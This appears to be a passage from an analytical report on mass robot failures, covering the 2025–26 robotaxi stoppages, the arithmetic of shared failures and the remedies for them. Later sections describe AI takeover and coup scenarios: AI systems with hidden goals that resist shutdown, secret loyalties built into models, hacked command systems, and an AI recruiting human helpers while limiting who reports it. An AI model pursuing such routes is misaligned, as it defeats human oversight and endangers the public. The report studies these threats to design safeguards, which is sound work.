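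The freeze reportedly stopped every robotaxi company, including those whose cars had worked normally that night, from adding cars or entering new cities. Existing services such as Pony.ai's could continue. The national review ended in late June, and some cities then began issuing licences again.

Apollo Go returned to Wuhan gradually. Residents saw its cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers, and by 3 August people in three districts could reportedly order rides. FintecDaily describes these as mostly suburban areas with simpler traffic, and says users in one waited a long time without getting a car. Waymo, by contrast, resumed most of its San Francisco service the day after the blackout.

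China has also drafted a mandatory national standard that is relevant to both events. According to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, the version completed on 16 June allows remote assistance, but the driving system should not depend on it to drive. If communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, the car has to handle the situation on its own, for example by stopping safely. Companies would have to show how their cars deal with such faults.

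If the final standard counts stopping in a lane of an elevated road as a safe stop, cars could comply and still block traffic as they did in Wuhan.

### Independent and shared failures

Each car in a fleet can be very reliable even though the fleet is at risk of stopping all at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each fails on average once in 10,000 hours. One of them fails about every ten hours. If each failure takes an hour to clear and the failures are independent, an average of 0.1 machines are out of action at any time. The probability that exactly k are out of action is approximately

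P(k) = e^(−0.1) × 0.1ᵏ/k!

Ten or more would be out of action together only about once in several hundred billion years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each machine's failures come from a cause that stops the whole fleet. Let λ be each machine's total failure rate and β the shared fraction. Then

individual failure rate = (1 − β)λ = 0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.00009 per hour

shared failure rate = βλ = 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 0.00001 per hour

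The shared failure happens once in 100,000 hours, or about 11.4 years. The table shows what to expect over that time.

| | All failures independent | One tenth shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that fail individually | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Machines that fail in a mass stoppage | 0 | 1,000, all at once |
| Total failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average time between failures for one machine | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
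| Most machines out of action together | About 4 | At least 1,000 |

A company that reports only its average failure rate would report the same figure in both cases. A few years without a mass stoppage wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because if one happens every 11.4 years on average, the chance of seeing none in three years is 77%. It would take about 34 years without one to be 95% confident that they are rarer than that. A country with ten such fleets, however, would have a mass stoppage roughly every 14 months.

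The shared cause can be outside the machines. In San Francisco, the cars all depended on traffic lights powered by the same grid, followed the same rule about when to ask for confirmation, and relied on the same team of agents to answer. An intruder could also reach many machines through a shared network link.

In real events, unlike in the model, the shared cause may affect only part of a fleet, as apparently happened in Wuhan. Nobody outside these companies knows the value of β. A company can still look for shared causes by listing everything that all its machines depend on and asking what the machines would do if each item failed.

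### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it limits | Main cost | When it helps least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onboard safe states | Harm from each stopped car | Development and testing | There is nowhere safe to stop |
| Early suspension | Number of cars in trouble | Lost trips and false alarms | The whole fleet stops without warning |
| Staged updates | Number of cars a bad change reaches | Useful fixes arrive later | The flaw needs a rare trigger |
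| Varied software | Number of cars with the same flaw | A second system to build and support | The shared cause is outside the software |
| Reserve staff | Length of the queue | Wages on ordinary days | Cars can't receive advice |
| Emergency plans | Time lost to improvising | Staff time and joint exercises | Nobody has tested the plan |

Onboard safe states are the most broadly useful remedy because they help regardless of what caused the stoppage. A car that can't get an answer could turn away from the junction and park, letting the ambulance pass. To do this, it needs enough working sensors and somewhere to park. On an elevated road, a car might have to drive to the next exit before stopping, so it must be able to keep driving for several minutes after losing its link.

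Operators need a warning to suspend a service early. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Suspending a service also doesn't clear the streets, because the cars still have to drive back past the same traffic lights that are out. This is probably one reason reports of stuck cars peaked after 5:55 pm.

A company may hesitate to suspend its fleet because the alarm could be false. Suppose suspending 800 cars for an hour costs $24,000 in lost fares, and a timely suspension during a real emergency prevents $100,000 of disruption. Suspending is worthwhile even if three alarms in four are false. But as with staffing, the rest of the city bears most of the disruption, so a regulator may need to set the threshold for suspending. If many residents come to depend on robotaxis, suspending them during an evacuation would also leave people without transport.

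Staged updates take little effort and work well for flaws that show up quickly. Suppose a bad update makes each car fail an average of once in 100 hours. If ten cars test it by driving nonstop for a day, there is a 91% chance that at least one fails. If the flaw causes a failure only once in 1,000 hours, the chance drops to 21%, and a 91% chance would require 100 cars. A flaw that appears only at traffic lights that have lost power might pass every stage. Staging also would not have stopped the San Francisco blackout from affecting the whole fleet, because the trigger was outside the cars.

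Varied software makes mass failures smaller. Suppose half of the shared failures in the 1,000-machine example come from software and half from the network. If the company runs two independent software systems on 500 machines each, a network failure still stops all 1,000 about once every 23 years, and one of the two systems fails about every 11 years and stops its 500 machines. The average number of machine failures is unchanged. The company also has to develop and support two systems, which may still share flaws if they were trained on the same data or use the same map.

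At $30 an hour, keeping 50 reserve agents on duty around the clock costs about $13 million a year, or $150 million for each mass stoppage if there is one every 11.4 years. On-call staff would cost less, but in San Francisco they would have had less than an hour to reach their desks before the service closed. Borrowing agents from other cities is cheaper and could help in a local blackout, but not if a bad update stopped cars in every city.

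A small reserve for the emergency hotline looks like much better value. The 31 calls from dispatchers took 156 minutes over five hours, including time on hold, so on average about half a call was in progress at any moment. Two people who answered only the city's dispatchers would cost about $526,000 a year, and they could have answered most of the calls promptly. They might not have kept up when several calls came at once, and they would also have needed a way to get cars moved.

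Some mathematics supports the city's demand that emergency plans grow with the fleet. When failures are independent, the spare capacity needed to cover random peaks grows roughly with the square root of the fleet's size, so a fleet four times as large needs about twice as much, but it needs four times as much for a shared failure. If 64 cars need retrieval and each takes a crew 45 minutes, ten crews finish in about five hours. With five times as many cars, the same ten crews need 24 hours.

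No single remedy covers both events. Blackout markings would probably not have helped in Wuhan, and a staged update would not have helped in San Francisco. A company that can afford only a few remedies should probably start with onboard safe states, a staffed hotline and staged changes, because the first two help after almost any failure and the third costs little.

### Fleets of unlike machines

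Both events involved cars from one company doing one job, so they can't show whether a mixed fleet is less likely to stop all at once. Both also became news because they went badly. Waymo says its confirmation checks worked in smaller outages, but there is no public count of surges that fleets handled without trouble. Two events are too few to estimate how often mass stoppages happen.

In both cases, the cars visibly stopped. If a shared flaw instead caused silent errors, like the pharmacy arm's, the hospital could suspend its machines only after somebody noticed the errors.

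In the hospital, a power cut could leave the carts without lifts and the drones without working chargers. All three makers' hotlines might be busy, and the staff would have to decide which machine to deal with first. A robotaxi company facing a blackout has to make similar choices, but it can give all its cars the same instruction to pull over. The closest the hospital can come is to write a separate plan for each type of machine and decide in advance who may give the order.

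## Scenarios of catastrophe involving many robots

San Francisco and Wuhan both continued to function when their robotaxis stopped. Many more things would have to go wrong before robots caused a catastrophe, and they would differ depending on whether the cause was an accident, a group of people or the AI systems themselves.

### The steps in each scenario

In the accident scenario, robots fail across essential services, such as food distribution, hospital supply and power-line repair, without anyone intending harm.

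1. Several vital services come to depend on robots.
2. The robots in those services share a flaw or a supplier.
3. Something triggers the flaw in most of them at about the same time.
4. People can't do the work by hand.
5. Repairs take longer than the stocks of food, medicine or fuel last.

Step 4 could happen even though people do most of this work today. Alt and colleagues point to the "ironies of automation", in which people who hand a job to machines lose the practical knowledge needed to do it, maintain the machines or even control them. Workplaces also change to suit the machines, as warehouses and ports already have, and changing them back can be as hard as undoing decades of building cities around cars.

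In step 5, repair crews must get the robots working again before stocks run out. Suppose 2,000 pharmacies each have three days of medicine, and each needs a crew to visit before its robots work again. If 100 crews make four visits a day, they need five days to reach every pharmacy, so 800 pharmacies run out before a crew arrives. Goemans and colleagues also warn of cascading failures, which spread and grow through systems that rely on one another. For example, the crews might be unable to travel because the fuel depots use the same robots.

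In the coup scenario, a small group uses robots to take power and keep it without the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers.

1. Robots can do enough of a soldier's work.
2. The group gains command of many of them.
3. The robots carry out illegal orders.
4. The rest of the armed forces don't stop them.
5. The group can run the country despite strikes and refusals.

In the AI takeover scenario, AI systems pursue their own goals through robots that people can't recall.

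1. An AI system has goals that its developers didn't intend, and nobody finds out in time.
2. It gains control of many capable robots.
3. People try to shut the robots down and fail.
4. The robots get power, parts and repairs without willing human help.
5. They overcome or outlast human resistance.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If each of five steps has a 50% chance, the sequence has about a 3% chance. At 80% per step, the chance is about 33%. Two careful people could easily differ by that much, and nobody has data to show who is right, because none of these catastrophes has happened. A list of steps also describes only one route, and other routes would add to the total risk. The lists can still show where a safeguard would stop the sequence.

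### Removing the human bottleneck

An AI system's reliance on people for physical tasks matters most when its aim is violent. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* argues that a sufficiently capable robot could gather the components of a weapon, assemble it and put it in place without anyone's help.

The white paper focuses mainly on robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm, rather than on clumsy robots. Published models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled benchmarks, and the paper predicts that companies will fix the remaining failures because nobody would buy a home robot that failed so often.

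It also predicts that robots will be harder to secure than chatbots. A chatbot's developer can block a user because the model runs on the developer's servers. A robot that can't wait for a response over a network needs its model on board, where somebody may be able to hack it or retrain it to remove the safeguards. Anyone who controlled a large number of generally capable robots would be powerful and very hard to dislodge.

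The white paper explains what a robot would add to a harmful aim much more convincingly than where the aim would come from. In the Gemini case, the alleged plan emerged from a long conversation with one person, and the white paper says there is no known evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted. It argues, however, that home robots will also have long interactions with people and accumulate memories of them, which could make the robots' behaviour harder to predict. This is plausible, but it is still a conjecture about products that few people own.

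### From robot soldiers to a coup

Coups have always needed people, and even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If robot soldiers obeyed one person, they would remove the check that human soldiers provide by being able to refuse orders.

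The report considers AI systems far more capable than today's and describes four ways a small group could gain control of military robots.

| Route | How the group gets control | Proposed safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed command structure | The robots put one leader's orders above the law | Spread command over several officials |
| Secret loyalty | A developer builds in hidden obedience to one person | Audit the models and use several independent suppliers |
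| Hacking | An intruder disables some robots and takes over others | Use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses first |
| Secret build-up | The group designs and makes its own robots | Have the government oversee weapons development closely |

The first three routes require armed forces that already use many autonomous robots, but not a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, often by appearing to have already won.

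Keeping power after a coup would take many more robots than seizing it. Suppose a country has 10 million people in vital physical jobs and all of them go on strike. A robot that works at human speed for all 168 hours of the week replaces about four people who work 40 hours each, so the new rulers would need about 2.4 million robots. Surrounding a parliament for a week might take a few thousand. Robots could therefore make a coup possible long before there were enough of them to replace the striking workers.

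Robots may not be necessary for a coup either. Forethought describes a scenario without robots in which officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everybody that the coup already has broad support.

A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, notes that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, with few people available to control those systems. If the systems had hidden goals, they could then take power for themselves.

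### Robots that build robots

A few million capable robots is far more than exist today, so both deliberate scenarios depend heavily on how fast the number grows. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the number could grow very fast once AI systems can do the cognitive work that people do. He reasons that such systems could also operate machinery, because remote work already includes tasks that require real-time control and spatial reasoning.

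At present, a country with a fixed number of workers gains little by building more factories, since it has nobody to staff them. The United States therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make robots to staff them, much more of the output could go into expansion.

Suppose 100 units of machinery can make 83 units of new machinery a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If a share s of the new output goes into expansion, then

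doubling time = ln 2/(0.83 × s) years

If all of it is reinvested, the machinery doubles in ten months. If half is reinvested, doubling takes 20 months, which is also Binder's figure. If a fifth is reinvested, doubling takes just over four years.

Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. His estimate uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and it assumes no new technology.

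Applying this to humanoids requires a starting stock. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. (The International Federation of Robotics' figure of about 7,000 covers only full-size humanoids from the suppliers in its sample.) If those 16,000 are the whole stock at the end of 2025, the number after t years with a doubling time of T years is

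N = 16,000 × 2^(t/T)

| Doubling time | Stock at the end of 2030 | Reaches one billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months, the recent trend in output | 16 million | End of 2033 |
| 1 year, roughly Binder's automated economy | 512,000 | End of 2041 |
| 2 years | 91,000 | End of 2057 |

None of these rows is a forecast. Denain and Rivière consider the six-month trend anomalous, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than work. The one-year figure assumes an economy in which robots already do everything, but today's humanoids can't build a factory.

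A more realistic version has two stages. In the first, people build the robots. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, when factories might be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. If output then rose smoothly to 5 million a year by the end of 2030, the world would have about 4.7 million humanoids, assuming none wear out.

In the second stage, robots take over the manufacturing. If their number doubles every year, there are 150 million at the end of 2035 and 4.8 billion at the end of 2040. If it doubles every three years, which is about the average for robot production today, there are 15 million and 47 million on those dates. The doubling time matters far more than the starting stock, since the two totals differ by a factor of a hundred after ten years.

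### Gears, factories and chips

Denain and Rivière found that the first parts to run out would be reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40. If robot makers bought the world's entire output of the scarcest kinds, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. A surge in demand might raise that to between 5 and 15 million by 2030, because reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips.

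Factories also take time to build. A Chinese company that hurries can open one in six to nine months, while in most Western countries a new building takes two years or more. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 20 sites the size of Tesla's largest, some 40,000 people to build the sites and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

A conspirator could hardly hide an operation of that size, but a coup might not need one that large. Agility, which makes humanoid robots, plans to employ 500 people at a factory meant to produce 10,000 robots a year. Even a few hundred people would be hard to keep quiet, so the secret build-up Forethought describes becomes much easier if AI systems and robots can replace those employees as well.

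Chips may be a harder limit than gears. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer study, suggests that the most advanced chips could be the main constraint, although he doubts that they would prevent fairly fast growth. Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow a fully automated economy. But this calculation applies to an economy that has already adjusted to fast growth, so it doesn't show how quickly anyone could build the first extra chip factories.

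He does expect a slow start. In his model, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two. If one task in 20 still needs a person, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people, since workers freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. He thinks regulation would delay the process more than stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

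According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists predict only a few percentage points of growth from AI at best. Binder objects that such forecasts usually assume AI will stay close to its present abilities. His own calculation begins after AI has learned to do everybody's job, so the two sides are largely answering different questions. One reader of Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder seems right in concluding that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

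### Dependence on power, parts and repair

Robots need electricity and spare parts, so people could simply stop supplying them. How well this works depends on how long the catastrophe takes.

Suppose a fleet runs for four hours on a charge, and a fifth of the working robots break beyond use each year. If somebody cuts the power, the whole fleet stops the same day. If the power stays on but nobody supplies parts, about half the robots still work after three years. Refusing to make spare parts would therefore not stop a coup that took a week.

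Cutting the power would be quicker, but the plotters might control the grid. Grid staff may also keep the power stations running whoever is in charge, because they need electricity at home. A hostile AI system could exploit the same reluctance to cut the power, though people who feared for their lives would have a stronger reason to accept a blackout.

Robots' dependence on maintenance is a much better defence against an AI takeover, because the robots would have to survive for years. They would need mines, chip factories, power stations and repair shops that worked without people. Alt and colleagues reply that robots could eventually build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. Binder's automated economy would need no human labour. If either is right, the defence works only while some essential job still requires people.

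### Whether a dangerous AI would need robots

An AI system with money or persuasive power could hire or persuade people to act for it instead of using robots, and *The Case for Physical AI Safety* accepts that this would be easier for now. If so, controlling robots wouldn't prevent the catastrophe, and the effort might be better spent on the AI system itself.

The more human helpers an AI system needs, the more people are likely to report it. Suppose one person in a thousand would run a dangerous errand for a stranger, and one in a hundred would report the request. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one helper, the AI system would have to ask about 3,000 people, and about 30 would report it. To find 10,000 helpers, it would have to ask about 10 million people, and about 100,000 would report it. It would draw fewer reports if it chose carefully whom to ask or disguised the purpose of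 each errand. Even so, robots would make more difference to a plan that needs thousands of helpers than to one that needs only a few, for which the system could hire people.

The objection is also not reassuring, because if an AI system can cause a catastrophe through people, the total risk is higher than the risk from the robot scenarios alone.

### When local failures spread

Most robot failures do harm in only one place. A cart hits a patient or an arm drops a vial, and the other machines keep working. Even when about 100 of Baidu's cars stopped together, police reported no injuries. Nearly all of the record so far supports the view that robots will cause many separate accidents but no catastrophe.

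This reassurance can fail because a shared cause can stop many robots at once without any warning in the ordinary accident figures, as the earlier calculation of mass stoppages showed. A mass failure is therefore credible, but it would be a catastrophe only if it also hit services for which people have no substitute. Residents of San Francisco and Wuhan could drive, walk or take a bus. A city whose food arrived only by robot would be more exposed, though its planners could reduce the danger cheaply by keeping larger stocks and having staff practise the work by hand.

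### What the evidence says about the deciding points

People who disagree about these scenarios mostly disagree about how dexterous robots will become, how many there will be, how long they will need human maintenance, how few people will command them, and whether anyone can reliably stop them. The production figures below come from Denain and Rivière, and the figure for AI developers comes from Forethought.

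| Point | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Forecast or trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dexterity | No system exceeded 13% success in any category of unfamiliar tasks in the largest independent trial | Companies have raised over $18.7 billion to improve it |
| Production | 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16 million drones in 2025 | 1.5 to 10 million humanoids and 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, if demand surges |
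| Human maintenance | A Waymo depot has about 70 workers | Binder expects full automation to remove the need, but gives no date |
| Concentration of command | Three companies' models had ever led a hard science test by April 2025, and Unitree sells about 40% of four-legged robots | Rising costs may reduce the number of leading AI developers |
| Reliable shutdown | San Francisco's robotaxis kept running for about 55 minutes after their requests surged | More onboard computing may make remote shutdown harder |

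The evidence on dexterity and maintenance counts strongly against a near-term AI takeover through robots. Robots that fail at most unfamiliar tasks can't keep a mine or a chip factory running while humans oppose them. The $18.7 billion total from *The Case for Physical AI Safety* shows that investors expect this to change, but they are often wrong about timing.

The same evidence is much less reassuring about a coup, because drones don't need hands. Denain and Rivière report that production of first-person-view drones for the war in Ukraine started in small workshops and grew to more than two million a year. People still fly most of these drones, so the missing part is software that can choose and carry out missions without a pilot. Developing that software is a different problem from getting a robot to fold laundry or fit a vial into a rack, and progress on one is weak evidence of progress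 on the other.

The figures on command measure control of the robots only indirectly. A company with 40% of a market doesn't necessarily control the robots it has sold, and a popular AI model may run under many separate owners. To measure concentration properly, a government would need to know who can send updates or orders to each fleet. This missing information matters more for the accidental scenario than any forecast in the table, because a flaw shared by robots that people depend on could cause a catastrophe even if the robots weren't very dexterous or didn't number in the billions.

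### How variety helps and hinders

If robots differ in body and software, an intruder or a hostile AI system needs several ways in and several sets of commands to control them all. Suppose a country's robots are divided equally among separate control systems, each with an independent 10% chance of coming under hostile control during a crisis.

| Separate systems | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that most fall |
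| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

Controlling the robots with five AI systems instead of one makes a catastrophe about a tenth as likely if it requires most of the robots, but four times as likely if a fifth of them is enough. A few battalions have been enough for some coups, so using different systems protects a country only if the remaining forces would step in to stop a coup. This is one reason Forethought recommends both using several suppliers and dividing command.

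The benefit also shrinks if the systems share a flaw. An additional 5% chance of a flaw common to all five raises the chance that most of them fall from 0.9% to nearly 6%. Forethought warns of shared flaws because a single leading AI project might design most military systems and reuse its software in a hurry.

Using different types of robots can slow down support during normal operation. In the earlier staffing example, splitting the fleet into five types made the mean wait for help 16 times as long. After an accident, crews would also need five repair procedures and five stocks of parts, so a failure that reached fewer robots could take longer to fix.

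The two effects are hard to separate because they have the same source. The software that let one OFFSET commander direct drones and wheeled robots together would have been just as useful to someone who stole the commander's password. One trained network already controls several of Google DeepMind's robot bodies. As such tools improve, the variety of robots in a mixed fleet will be less of an obstacle to supervising the fleet or seizing it.

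A central off switch raises the same problem, since whoever holds it can disable every robot in the country. One answer is to make the robots easier to stop than to command. Suppose three officials hold keys, and any one of them can stop the fleet but only two together can give it new orders. If each can be reached 90% of the time, independently of the others, somebody can stop the fleet 99.9% of the time and two can direct it 97% of the time. A single corrupt official can halt the robots but can't use them. This would work well for hospital carts but badly for an army under attack, where one false order to stop could decide the battle.
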